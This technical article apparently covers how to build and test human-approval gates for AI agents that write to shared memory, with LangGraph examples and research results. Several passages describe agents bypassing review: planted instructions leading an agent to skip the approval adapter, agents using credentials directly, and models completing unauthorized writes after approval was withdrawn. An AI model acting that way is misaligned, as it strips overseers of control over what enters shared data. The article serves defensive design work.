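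Louis settled on a separate service outside the graph. Each worker interrupts individually, and the service collects the requests, merges duplicates, gets the reviewer's feedback and sends each worker its answer by interrupt ID. He also tested what happens when a graph has more parallel tasks than it may run at once. LangGraph ran all of them before it surfaced any interrupt. If that holds generally, the service receives a complete batch, but a fast worker's question can go unanswered for a long time while a slow worker finishes.

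Louis needed his workers to continue after the review, but a worker that only proposes a note is done once it returns the note. A single review node after the workers can then show every proposal, without a separate service.

Merging drafts after they are reviewed can produce text that nobody has approved. Another forum member, pawel-twardziak, answered Louis with a sample script in which three workers draft text and pause for approval, and a final node then asks a model to combine the drafts into one summary. Nobody reviews that summary, and the final node receives every draft, including any that the reviewer sent back for revision. This does no harm in a demonstration that approves everything automatically, but in the refund case the combined text could go into the knowledge base. If a model does the merging, the approval pause should come after the merge. The reviewer should still see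 the original proposals, since a model that combines "60 days" with two mentions of "30 days" may leave out the disagreement.

#### Conflicts between separate runs

Batch review only helps when the proposals come from the same run. Agents handling two customers' conversations in separate runs can each propose a refund note with no information about the other run. The forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* describes the usual result, in which two agents read the same data, both make reasonable changes, and the later write replaces part of the earlier one.

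An approval pause makes this more likely, because the time between reading and writing grows from perhaps a second to however long the reviewer takes. LangChain advises rereading the outside data after a long interrupt, just before the write. In the refund graph, `draft` would record the current entry, and `commit` would compare it with the entry now in the knowledge base. If a colleague had changed it, the run would go back to `review` and show both versions.

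That leaves a short gap between the comparison and the write. The post *Feature Request* on LangChain's forum proposes closing it by adding an expected-value argument to `put`. The database would update the entry only if it still matched that value, and otherwise report a conflict so the program could retry. The current reference page for LangChain's `put` lists no such argument, and the method returns nothing that would reveal a conflict. Until that changes, a team can write the conditional update in SQL or send all commits through a single process that handles them one at a time.

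### Subgraphs

A gate in the parent graph doesn't cover writes inside a subgraph. If the refund agent calls a research subgraph that saves its findings, the 60-day note can reach the knowledge base before the parent graph gets to `review`.

LangChain's troubleshooting advice can lead developers to write a finding to shared state before anyone has approved it. A parent graph may not see a subgraph's changes immediately, because each subgraph keeps its own checkpoint namespace. LangChain suggests using the store for data that has to cross between graphs, or configuring the subgraph to write to the parent's checkpoint. The store solves the visibility problem but takes the finding out of the private thread state. Where a write needs approval, the subgraph should return the finding to the parent as part of its state. Both graphs need a field for the finding. Otherwise, according to a comment in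 pawel-twardziak's script, LangGraph may drop the update.

In Burr, a parent application's `halt_before` list has no effect on actions inside a nested application. The action that runs the nested application has to stop that application at the human step and pass the request up to the parent, for example by setting `need_input=True`.

### Background writes that never reach the gate

Many agents update their memory outside the main run. After a conversation ends, a background process reads the transcript and saves facts that seem useful. *Feature Request* mentions such processes as a source of conflicting writes to LangGraph's store. They can also save information that a reviewer has rejected. For example, the reviewer rejects the 60-day note and the graph ends correctly, but a few minutes later the memory process finds "60 days" in the transcript and saves it to the store.

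Other background writes come from the agent's own run but finish late. Neo4j's *Buffered (fire-and-forget) writes* describes an agent that queues memory writes and answers the user before the database has stored them. The gate must come before the agent queues a write, because a separate process empties the queue without going through the graph.

Programs can also bypass the graph. LangChain's *Store or update an item* documents a web endpoint, `PUT /store/items`, that changes the store directly. An import script or admin page that calls it can write to the store without triggering an interrupt.

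Teams can have a background memory process write candidate facts to the pending area instead of saving them directly. A gated graph then picks up the entries and submits them for approval. For stronger protection, only the commit step should hold credentials to write to the knowledge base.

A team can also put a check around the store object, but checking only `put` would miss other writes. In the published source code, `put` and `delete` both go through `batch`, which any node can also call directly. The asynchronous methods go through a separate method, `abatch`.

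### Testing a rejection

The simplest test of a gate is to reject a proposal and confirm that the shared store hasn't changed.

```python
before = snapshot(store)

paused = graph.invoke({"question": refund_question}, config)
assert "__interrupt__" in paused
assert snapshot(store) == before      # while the request waits

graph.invoke(Command(resume={"action": "reject"}), config)
wait_for_background_jobs()
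assert snapshot(store) == before      # after the rejection
```

1. Put a correct entry, "Refund window: 30 days", in a test store and take a snapshot of the whole store. LangGraph's `search` returns only 10 items by default and gives no warning when it leaves some out, so `snapshot` has to page through the results. It should include each entry's `updated_at` time, which reveals an entry that the agent overwrote and then restored.
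2. Replace the model with a stub that always proposes "60 days", and run the graph until it pauses. Compare the store with the snapshot before answering. An agent that writes first and deletes after a rejection fails here, even if it would pass a check at the end.
3. Reject the proposal, let the run finish, and wait for memory processes and write queues to complete. Compare again.
4. Repeat the test for each tool, worker and subgraph that can propose a note.
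5. Approve one proposal as a control. Otherwise a graph that never writes anything would pass. Have the stub return "draft 1" on its first call and "draft 2" on its second, and check that the store contains "draft 1".

*Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of how frameworks pause and resume, uses a counter that goes up each time a tool takes effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5 running an agent in LangGraph 1.2.9, the counter stood at 0 during the pause and at 1 after the approval. It stayed at 1 when the testers sent an extra resume command. The counter is also useful for testing rejections, where it should stay at 0 throughout, and outside systems such as email that have no store to compare.

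A team should run the test on the deployed server as well as on a developer's machine, because anton's repeated task appeared only after deployment. The test covers only the routes somebody thought to include, so it can't rule out other routes to the store.

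## Tying an approval to the exact write it permits

Suppose the refund graph pauses in the right place, a reviewer named Alice approves the note, and the audit log records "Alice approved". That entry doesn't give the code enough information to decide whether to save the note. It doesn't identify the text Alice read, the evidence she saw, the version of the company's review rules that applied, or the route the run took through the graph. If the model redrafts the note after she answers, the entry could be mistaken for approval of the new draft.

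In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the write depends on a record of all these things. They point out that before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually held the login that authorized it, so one credential tied the approval to the action. Now the agent may hold the merge credential while the reviewer reads the change in a different program, and the merge can go ahead without her approval.

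### A record that the write depends on

In this design, only a program called an adapter can make the protected write. Before writing, the adapter looks for an approval record in a ledger, a list that programs can add to but not alter, and compares the record with the write it is about to make. A separate transaction manager sets the values for the comparison, and the agent cannot change them.

| What the adapter compares | For the refund note | A wrong write that it blocks |
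|---|---|---|
| The path of the run | `read_contract`, `draft`, `review`, `commit` | A note that reached `commit` without passing a gate |
| The review rules and the visible part of the ledger | Rules version 12, ledger entries 1 to 8,340 | A note approved under a different version of the rules |
| The text | The hash of "Refund window: 30 days" | The 60-day draft, or a redraft |
| The origin of a reused or automatic approval | Alice's decision last week on the same note and clause | An old approval applied to a new contract |

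The adapter writes only if the change, the evidence, the rule version and the path all match the approval. Otherwise, the run goes back for validation or a new review. None of the agent tools, rule checkers and workflow engines that Bindschaedler and colleagues surveyed meets all four conditions as shipped. GitHub's branch protection, for example, ties an approval to the code change but not to the other three.

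The system has to record the approval in the ledger before the write happens. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design note for software that runs agents in the TYPO3 content management system, describes a defect that this order prevents. The function that recorded approvals caught every error, logged a warning and carried on, so an agent could run a destructive tool call with no record of who had approved it. The software now blocks a write if it can't save the approval. Read-only steps still run and rejections still take effect, since neither changes any data.

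A record doesn't prove that the write took place, because the store may fail just after the record is made. The adapter then retries with an identifier derived from the record, so a store that discards duplicates applies the write only once.

### Every path to the write needs a gate

Suppose a developer is tired of approving spelling corrections and adds a shortcut to the refund graph:

```
read_contract --> draft --> review ------> commit
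                    |                        ^
                    +----> minor_edit -------+
```

`draft` sends new notes to `review` and small changes to existing entries to `minor_edit`, which tidies the wording and passes the text to `commit`. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" alters one character, so it counts as a small change. The wrong note reaches the knowledge base without pausing for approval, even though the graph has a working approval gate and any test of the `review` branch would pass.

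A plan validator looks for routes that reach `commit` without passing through `review`. On a small graph, you can do this by hand by deleting `review` and checking whether any route still leads to `commit`. If none does, `review` dominates `commit` in graph theory terms. Here a route remains, and the simplest fix is to send `minor_edit` to `review` as well.

The developer could instead give each branch its own gate, with a copy editor approving wording and the contracts team approving new rules. The plan then has to state which gate each branch requires, and an approval for one branch must not count for another. Otherwise, a copy editor's approval could authorize a new refund rule.

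A run may also depart from the plan, so the adapter checks the list of steps the run took. The list must match a path in the plan and include an approved gate of the right kind. The runtime produces this list, or the validator rebuilds it from signed records of each step. The model never supplies it, because an agent could then list a gate it had skipped.

The validator works only on plans without loops. If rejected drafts go back for rewriting, the developer has to write out each round in sequence, up to some maximum. A route missing from the plan, such as a background memory process, is a more serious problem because the plan looks fully covered without it.

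### The rules stay fixed during a run

Suppose the company decides at noon that only the contracts team may approve refund notes. A run that began at 11:50 is waiting for Alice, who works in support. The transaction manager recorded version 12 of the rules when the run began, and the adapter accepts only a decision made under that version. The manager also fixed how much of the ledger the run can read, so a decision that another run adds at 11:55 can't serve as a precedent for this one.

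An auditor can therefore tell later which rules applied and which earlier decisions the run could have used. The drawback is that Alice's approval at 12:10 meets the four conditions, so the note goes in under rules the company has already replaced. A company that wants new rules to apply at once has to cancel open runs or add another check at the moment of writing.

### The saved text must match the approved text

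A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data almost certainly changes the code. The approval record contains the hash of the approved text. Before saving, the adapter computes the hash of the text it is about to save and compares the two. If one node drafts the text, asks for approval and saves the result, the redraft that no reviewer saw fails this comparison.

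When someone edits a draft, the record must hold hashes of the draft, the change and the result. If Alice changes "60" to "30", the system applies her change before it saves the record, and the adapter then accepts only the 30-day text.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a permit is not linked to the exact write that was checked. The system checked an update that marked an invoice "paid" and issued a permit for it, and the test then swapped in an update that marked the invoice "cancelled". Without the link, the system saved the swapped update in all 20 runs, even though it still checked signatures, expiry dates and single use. With the link in place, it rejected the swapped update in all 20.

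The hash should cover the destination too, or the agent could save "Refund window: 30 days" under the wrong product. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an approval for ticket 42 and a request to change ticket 99. The approval is still valid and neither ticket has changed, but the approval doesn't cover the request. The hash shouldn't cover too much, though. TYPO3 hashes only the pending tool calls, because the conversation transcript changes every round and including it would make every approval look out of date.

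The timing of the comparison also matters. In an older version of the TYPO3 software, the check came before a process had claimed the paused run. Two reviewers could open the same request at once. If one approved it, the agent continued and could pause again with a different request. The other reviewer's click could then approve that new request, which she had never seen. Now each decision carries the hash of what the reviewer saw, and the software checks that hash after claiming the run. Even a matching hash doesn't help if the approval screen leaves out part of what the agent will execute.

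### Reusing an earlier approval

If another customer's thread proposes the same 30-day note next week, Bindschaedler and colleagues let the system reuse Alice's decision instead of asking her again, provided it passes three tests. The review rules must be the same version. The two cases must match exactly after the system normalizes differences such as line endings. Alice must still have the authority to decide, which the system can confirm by looking for a revocation or checking that her credentials have not expired.

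The system then writes a new record for the new run. The record contains hashes of the current text and evidence, and a pointer to Alice's decision. A reused approval can't be the basis for another reuse, so each pointer leads to a person's decision or to an automatic rule the company has authorized.

Whether an approval can be reused safely depends on what the system counts as the same case. For pull requests, the comparison covers the repository, the rule version, the results of automated checks and the code change. For the refund note, it would need to cover the text, the destination and the contract clause. If a developer left the clause out of the comparison, the system could reuse Alice's approval of "30 days" after the company had changed the contract to 14 days.

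An automatic rule skips human review for a class of cases, such as pull requests that change only documentation. The policy has to specify in advance which cases the rule covers, which checks must pass, what those checks can miss, and how to undo a mistake. A record of matching human reviewers' decisions is not enough to authorize the rule.

### The agent must not hold the credential

None of these checks helps if the agent can write to the knowledge base directly. An agent with the database password can skip the adapter, perhaps because an attacker planted an instruction or a developer gave it a convenient helper function. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require that only the adapter hold the credential. They suggest short-lived tokens that each work for one transaction and one text. A company could also block the agent's network access to the store, except through a proxy that checks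 approvals, or isolate the agent's tools so that they can only send write requests to the adapter.

Many agent programs don't meet this requirement. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor restrict file and network access, but commands run in their terminals can typically access the user's credentials. In the refund graph, `draft` and `commit` would normally run in the same Python process, so `draft` can read any password that `commit` can. Moving the write into a separate service solves this.

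GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents on GitHub's automation service, separates proposing changes from making them. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in an ordinary automated workflow shares one trust domain by default, so a misbehaving agent could read authentication secrets. In Agentic Workflows, the agent's job has read-only permissions and outputs a list of requested changes. Separate jobs with write permission make those changes after the agent finishes. GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly change the repository.

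Separating the credential does not by itself ensure that a person approves the write. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically.

### Results on test plans and recorded reviews

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of their design but not a running system. To test path coverage, they generated 999 plans from 333 branching layouts. Some were sound, and others had a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate, or a gate on only some of the paths. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This shows that the algorithm finds the faults they planted, but not how hard it would be for an agent to get around the adapter.

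They also converted 271,035 public traces of human review into ledger records. The traces cover pull requests written by coding agents, machine translations from Wikimedia's translation tool, and suggestions from a writing assistant. The recomputed hash matched the recorded one in all 252,386 cases where the data included the reviewed text.

The researchers then went through the traces in order, using only earlier decisions as precedents. They counted how many reviews the system could have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the person's.

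| | Code review | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped, reuse only | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement across all decisions, reuse only | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped, reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement across all decisions, reuse and rules | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Disagreement among skipped reviews, reuse and rules | About 1% | About 42% | About 38% |

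Exact repeats are rare in code review, so reuse saved almost nothing there. The rule for documentation changes saved more, with few disagreements. In writing, where no automatic rule applied, reuse avoided most reviews, but the result often differed from the writer's answer.

Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted as the same case. The code review comparison includes the code change itself. The writing comparison includes the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion, so two different suggestions at the same point count as one case. The translation comparison likewise includes the source passage but not the draft translation. A company that reuses approvals for shared notes should include the note's text in its comparison.

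The shortcut for translations did worst. It skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed checks on glossary terms and structure. Adding it raised the share of skipped reviews by 8.21 percentage points and the share of disagreements by 5.20, which implies a disagreement rate of about 63% (5.20/8.21) among the cases it skipped. The same calculation gives about 32% for reuse alone. Translators in this dataset either approved a draft or edited it, so the shortcut would have published roughly 12,300 passages without the edits translators made.

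Each ledger record includes the rule behind the decision, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this one rule. They also searched all 25,004 disagreements among skipped translations for patterns that the rule's checks would miss. In 1,768 cases the translator had smoothed awkward phrasing, in 1,531 they had moved phrases, and in 145 they had changed a technical term. The other 86% remain unclassified, and nobody verified the labels by hand.

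Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, because a translator may reword a correct sentence as a matter of taste, and a reviewer may approve a wrong one. The study didn't compare the design with any deployed approval system. The public data also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the reuse figures measure how often cases repeat, not how many approvals the system could validly have reused.

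The design also can't correct a bad decision. If Alice approves "60 days" with the contract in front of her, all four conditions hold and the wrong note goes into the knowledge base.

### When an approval goes out of date

Alice's approval may also be correct when she gives it but out of date by the time the adapter acts on it. Suppose she approves "30 days" on Friday, and the company changes the contract to 14 days over the weekend. If the run resumes on Monday, the hash, the path and the fixed rules all still match.

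Rereading the contract just before the write would catch this change. Permission can also change during the pause, and LangChain advises developers to check that it is still valid before the write. If withdrawing permission must take effect immediately, the check should happen at the moment of the write.

LangGraph leaves these checks to the developer. Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain's approval component with five models that were updating tickets, and scripted changes that invalidated the approval before the write ran. The component applied all 28 writes that reached approval in these cases, because it rechecks nothing when it resumes. The software refused all 28 once it had an added check just before the tool and another inside the ticket system's write. Since every case included a scripted change, the result doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

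Telling the model about a change helps, but not reliably. In another experiment, the instructions allowed a write only while its approval still held. GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task with an unauthorized write in 25 of 36 runs when the change came without notice, and in 1 of 36 when the model received a notice. For Gemma 4 31B, the counts were 34 and 10. A notice can't help if the approver withdraws permission after the model's last turn.

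A developer has to choose which facts an approval depends on, and including too many causes needless refusals. Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field nobody had read could block a write. When a model proposed two writes to one ticket in a single message, the first write changed the version and invalidated the approval for the second. Tying the refund note's approval to clause 4 would be better than tying it to the whole contract, because otherwise a corrected typo in clause 9 would send the note back to Alice.

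### When another service holds the approval

Many companies keep approvals in a separate system, such as a change-management tool. The knowledge base can check that its own entry hasn't changed, but that check won't detect an approval withdrawn elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro compared several checks on a ticket system that had a separate approval service. The approval changed during the tests, but the ticket did not. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs.

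| Check before the write | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| The ticket is unchanged | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Read both services again, then write | Write blocked | Write goes through |
| Check, then get a reservation from the approval service | Write blocked | Write blocked |

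A reservation permits one exact write. It specifies the text, the target and the target's version, works once, and expires after a set time. The ticket system uses it up in the same database transaction that changes the ticket. The approval service doesn't issue a reservation if somebody has withdrawn the approval.

Withdrawing an approval after the service has issued the reservation has no effect until the reservation expires, so a short expiry time is safer. In a test with the two services on separate cloud machines and sixteen clients writing to different tickets, about 97% of writes finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and almost all finished within 300. When all sixteen wrote to the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version named in the other reservations.

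A program that collects facts from several services can also mix up two approvals. Suppose Bob approved the refund note against version 7 of the contract, and Alice approved it against version 8, the current one, but then withdrew her approval. The program checks whether any approval is still active, and Bob's is. It then checks whether any approval refers to the current contract, and Alice's does. Both checks pass even though no active approval covers the current contract. The program has to apply every check to the same approval.

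If the request changes, LangChain recommends submitting a new job to the outside system instead of changing the original through the answer that resumes the graph. The existing approval covers only the old request.

### Writes that follow from an approved write

Saving the refund note can cause further writes. Databases often have triggers, which are rules that run automatically when data changes, and one might copy new notes to a public help page. The note's hash would still match Alice's approval, even though she never agreed to publish the note.

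Zhang and colleagues built a system called EffectMatch to catch such changes. Before the run, the application lists the changes it permits. The database then makes the changes in an open transaction, so they can still be undone. EffectMatch compares all the changes it finds with the list and completes the transaction only if they match. In three database tasks, the researchers introduced hidden extra writes, missing rows and altered values. EffectMatch rejected all 27 wrong results, while ordinary transactions saved all 27. Each approval also works only once. When the researchers removed that limit, replaying an approval caused a duplicate effect in all 20 runs.

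Someone other than the agent has to list the permitted changes for each kind of operation, since the agent would otherwise be approving its own work. Writing these lists takes effort. EffectMatch also works best with systems that can hold a change back for inspection. With an outside service that can't, EffectMatch may detect an unapproved effect afterwards and stop the steps that depend on it, but it cannot undo the effect.

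## Why a wrong shared judgment usually costs more than a wrong draft

A reviewer's time costs money, and reviewers sometimes reject sound proposals. An approval gate is therefore worth having only where the errors it stops would do more harm than the reviews.

### When a review pays for itself

The comparison needs six quantities. The values here are invented for the refund example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
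|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that a proposal is wrong | 0.05 |
| c | Catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops or corrects | 0.5 |
| K | Cost of one review | $2 |
| f | Share of sound proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects | 0.05 |
| V | Value of a sound proposal | $10 |
| L | Loss from a wrong proposal that gets through | Varies |

Without a gate, an average proposal is worth (1 − p)·V − p·L to the company. With a gate, it is worth (1 − p)·(1 − f)·V − p·(1 − c)·L − K. The gate pays when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to:

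```
p·c·L > K + (1 − p)·f·V
```

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents on an average proposal. The right side is the cost of the review plus the value of the sound proposals she turns away. With these values, the left side is 0.025 × L and the right side is $2 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $10, or $2.475, so the gate breaks even when L is $99.

Suppose a wrong refund promise costs the company $5 on average, since many customers never act on it. A gate on replies would then spend $2.475 per reply to save 12.5 cents. For a wrong note, the loss is roughly:

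```
L = reads before discovery × share of readers who adopt it
    × loss per adoption + clean-up
```

Leaving clean-up aside for the moment, the same $5 error gives quite different answers.

| Case | L | Break-even loss | Does the gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reply to one customer | $5 | $99 | No |
| Wrong note, 40 reads, 98% of readers adopt it | $196 | $99 | Yes |
| Wrong note, 40 reads, 15% of readers adopt it | $30 | $99 | No |
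| Wrong note, 40 reads, 98% adopt it, reviewer catches only 20% of errors | $196 | About $248 | No |

The two adoption rates were measured in a benchmark of shared agent memory. At 98%, a read costs $4.90 on average, and the gate starts to save money at 21 reads. At 15%, a read costs 75 cents on average, and the note needs more than 132 reads before the gate saves money.

The last row shows how much depends on the reviewer. If she approves most notes without opening the contract, the company pays for reviews and keeps most of the errors. The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to guess, so it should be measured by testing reviewers on realistic proposals.

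The formula slightly undervalues the gate because it leaves out the value of corrections. A reviewer who changes "60" to "30" both stops an error and gives the company a correct note. If every catch were an edit like this, the break-even loss would fall to $89. But K should also include the cost of making customers wait, which could easily exceed the cost of the reviewer's time.

A wrong draft can do more harm than a wrong shared judgment. A reply promising a business customer a $4,000 refund is far above the threshold if it is sent, while a wrong note that no run ever looks up does no harm.

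### How long a wrong note stays in use

If the agent handles five refund questions an hour, 40 reads take eight hours. Whether a note that is read more often does more damage depends on how people find errors. If a colleague audits the knowledge base once a month, reads accumulate until the audit, and a note read ten times as often does ten times as much damage.

Traffic matters less if readers find the errors. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 40 chance of noticing that the note is wrong and reporting it. The note then gets 40 reads on average before someone reports it, whatever the traffic. That takes eight hours at five reads an hour and 40 days at one read a day, but the loss is $196 either way.

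The 60-day note would probably go uncorrected longer than most errors, because an agent that accepts it has no reason to report it and a customer who gets a longer refund window than the contract allows has no reason to complain. If the note said 10 days instead, customers would soon complain.

### How often agents repeat a false entry

The case for a gate on notes depends on readers believing what they find in the store. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. Its Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB), released in September 2026, has two parts. CPB-Static compares admission decisions with fixed correct answers, without running a team of agents. CPB-Live runs six agents for six rounds with a shared store.

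In each round of CPB-Live, agents receive source documents, read the store and propose candidates. An admission policy decides whether to promote each candidate, ask for more evidence, keep it private or abstain. Only promoted candidates enter the store. At the end, another agent, the consumer, answers a question using only the store.

The researchers invented all the scenarios, so they know which claims are false and which documents copy one another. In one scenario, two web pages name different people as the new head of the Croften county board, and two rounds later an official record confirms one of the names. The researchers ran 100 configurations with each of four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5).

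| False entries in the store | True entry also there? | Questions | Answers giving the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 553 | 98% |
| 1 | Yes | 160 | 15% |
| 2 | No | 22 | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 0% |
| 3 or more | No | 57 | 89% |
| 3 or more | Yes | 24 | 42% |

With one false entry and nothing to contradict it, the rate was between 97% and 99% for all four models. Claude Opus 5, by far the strongest, had the lowest rate, but only by a percentage point or two.

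The rate is so high partly because the consumer was told that the store held "vetted beliefs" and was instructed to use nothing else and to reply "unknown" if the store had no answer. The 98% therefore applies to an agent with no other source. The refund agent is in that position if it looks up the window in the knowledge base and doesn't reopen the contract. If it also has the contract, the 15% is probably closer, although CPB didn't test that arrangement.

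The 15% counts only answers that gave the false value alone. Another 46 of the 160 answers named both values, and including them raises the share containing the false value to 44% overall, from 16% for Claude Opus 5 to 60% for Qwen. At 60%, 40 reads would cost $120, and the gate would again save more than it costs. But an answer that names both values probably does less harm than one that gives only the false value, because the conflict is visible.

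All the questions with a competing true entry came from one type of scenario, in which an official document later confirms the truth. A correct note without official backing might protect readers less.

### Automatic rules in place of a reviewer

Software could filter candidates more cheaply than a person. CPB-Live compared eight admission policies, none with a human reviewer. The ranges below cover the four models.

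| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Consumer gave the false value | Consumer gave the true value, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model judges it | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
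| Two sources that are not copies support it | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| A fresh, authoritative source supports it without contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

With every model, the rule requiring two separate sources rejected true claims more often than false ones. Two related rules, one from a proposal called GovMem, performed similarly. Under these rules, the consumer rarely repeated a falsehood, but it also rarely gave a correct answer because the store held so little.

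Applying the cost formula to the Qwen results gives the loss per committed error at which each automatic rule breaks even, assuming that the rules cost nothing to run and that errors and sound proposals have the same frequency and value as before. The two-source rule stops 69% of false claims but rejects 87% of true ones, so it breaks even at $239. The rule based on authoritative sources stops 84% and rejects 52%, so it breaks even at $118. The $2 reviewer who catches half the errors breaks even at only $99, because she rejects just 5% of sound proposals.

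This calculation somewhat overstates the harm from the rules, because it counts every rejected true claim as a loss, even when the store already holds a copy. Llama's agents restated claims so often that the authoritative-source rule could reject 87% of true candidates and still leave the consumer with the right answer in 65% of cases.

The authoritative-source rule was the best of those tested, but it depends on correct labels. Under this rule, the consumer never repeated a reworded copy of a false claim when it was labeled as a web page, but repeated it in 70% of configurations when the label was changed to an official register document. The rule also produced no correct answers in scenarios that mixed background facts with later documents.

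The two-source rule blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim, but it counted a paraphrase as a second source, and the consumer then repeated the falsehood in 68% of configurations. Li and colleagues also tried a version with perfect information about which documents were copies. That version blocked the paraphrases, but two sources can be independent and both be wrong. When a second, independent source repeated a false claim, this version admitted the claim in 95% of configurations, compared with 90% for true claims in the same position.

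Two published tools did little better. Mem0, a memory layer that merges duplicates as it saves them, merged up to 86% of admitted entries into existing ones, but the store still held a false entry in about as many configurations as before. The consistency check from a defense called A-MemGuard rejected between 0% and 18% of false claims, because a source document supported most of them.

The refund agent misread a correct contract, so a check that compares its note with clause 4 could catch the error. That kind of check could not catch CPB's false claims, because the source documents themselves are false.

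### Whether false entries multiply

The cost formula counts how many readers one wrong note reaches. It leaves out agents that read the note, restate it and save new copies for others to read. If agents did this often, the loss would grow faster than the formula predicts.

CPB tested this by admitting every claim and switching off the agents' access to the shared store, while the consumer could still read it. The test covered 60 configurations with each of two models.

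| | Qwen, reading the store | Qwen, not reading | Claude Opus 5, reading the store | Claude Opus 5, not reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per configuration | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| False entries written | 33 | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| Consumer reads with a false entry present | 147 | 147 | 115 | 122 |
| Consumer gave the false value | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% |

With Claude Opus 5, preventing agents from reading one another's entries eliminated about three quarters of the candidates but only one false write. The false claims came from the source documents, and agents proposed them whether or not they could read the store.

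The test left out Llama, whose agents repeated themselves the most. When the policy admitted everything, they wrote 735 false entries over 100 configurations, compared with 62 for Qwen. But the number of consumer reads with a false entry present was almost the same, 265 for Llama and 263 for Qwen, because a single false entry is enough to expose a reader. The extra copies would matter more during clean-up, when somebody has to find them all.

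This count of reads, which Li and colleagues call "damage", measures exposure in a simulation. A read counts if a false entry was available at the time, whether or not the answer used it, and the simulation involves no money or customers. In the cost formula, the count corresponds only to the number of reads. CPB also can't measure how long a wrong entry would last in a real company, because none of its policies retracts entries. All 1,695 false entries that the policies admitted stayed in the store to the end.

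The test also lasted only six rounds. An admission rule that counts supporting sources might let in more errors as restatements accumulate, but the researchers didn't test such a rule.

### How errors spread between agents

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), an independent group, studied agents that talk to each other instead of reading a store. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents debated commonsense, factual and moral questions. None was adversarial, but one, two or all three had read a false passage relevant to the question.

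When only one of the three agents had read the misleading passage, the other two usually outvoted it. On the commonsense questions, one misinformed agent caused only 25–28% of the accuracy loss that three caused. When all three had read the passage, accuracy fell by 14 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

These conditions roughly match the difference between a private error and a shared one. A wrong finding in one agent's thread state resembles the case with one misinformed agent. Committing it to a store that all three agents read resembles the case with three, where there is no longer a majority that hasn't been misinformed. On the commonsense questions, the loss would be about four times as large.

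Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than that of any other agent that disagreed with them. The misinformed agent mattered because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. Its peers adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0–17% when it spoke first.

A single agent that read a false passage lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy, so it adopted false claims much less often than the 98% rate in CPB. The models had some relevant information from training and could use it to answer correctly despite the passage. Training doesn't give a model a particular company's refund window, so CPB's invented facts are the better comparison for the refund note.

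*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false claim survives being stored in memory. A scripted group of agents argued for a wrong answer, the system condensed the discussion into a summary, and the test agent later answered with only that summary as background. Of the questions each model had previously answered correctly, GPT-5 now got 3% wrong, Claude 4 Sonnet 11%, and Llama 3.1 8B 85%. The group was trying to persuade, so this is a harsher test than an honest mistake, and the models are now old. Still, the results varied so much between models that a company has reason to measure how often the model it uses adopts false claims from memory.

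Passing text between agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied chains of three agents in which each refined the previous one's answer. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 along the chain, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Agents in such a chain have the job of reworking the text, whereas an agent that looks up the refund window takes the note as given.

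*HARP* (Rahman, Haider and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring harm amplification, which is the harm across a whole system divided by the harm where the error entered. In the refund example, a $5 error that costs $196 has a ratio of about 39, mostly because of the number of readers.

### What it costs to undo a shared judgment

Correcting the note is quick, but finding everything the agent based on "60 days" takes much longer. By the time somebody notices the error, the agent may have used the figure in replies and account summaries, and saved a second note that relies on it, such as "Premium customers: 90 days, 30 more than standard".

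*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that tracks these connections. It shares several authors with CPB, so the two sources are not independent. Each record in the system lists the records it came from. When someone retracts a belief, the system follows those links to everything derived from it and treats each item according to its type.

| Derived item | What MemTX does | In the refund case |
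|---|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it | The 90-day note for premium customers |
| A summary, profile or shared copy | Sets it aside until it can be rebuilt from sound sources | The account summary |
| A reversible action | Records that it needs compensating | A reminder scheduled for day 60 |
| An irreversible action | Records it as leaked | An email to the customer |

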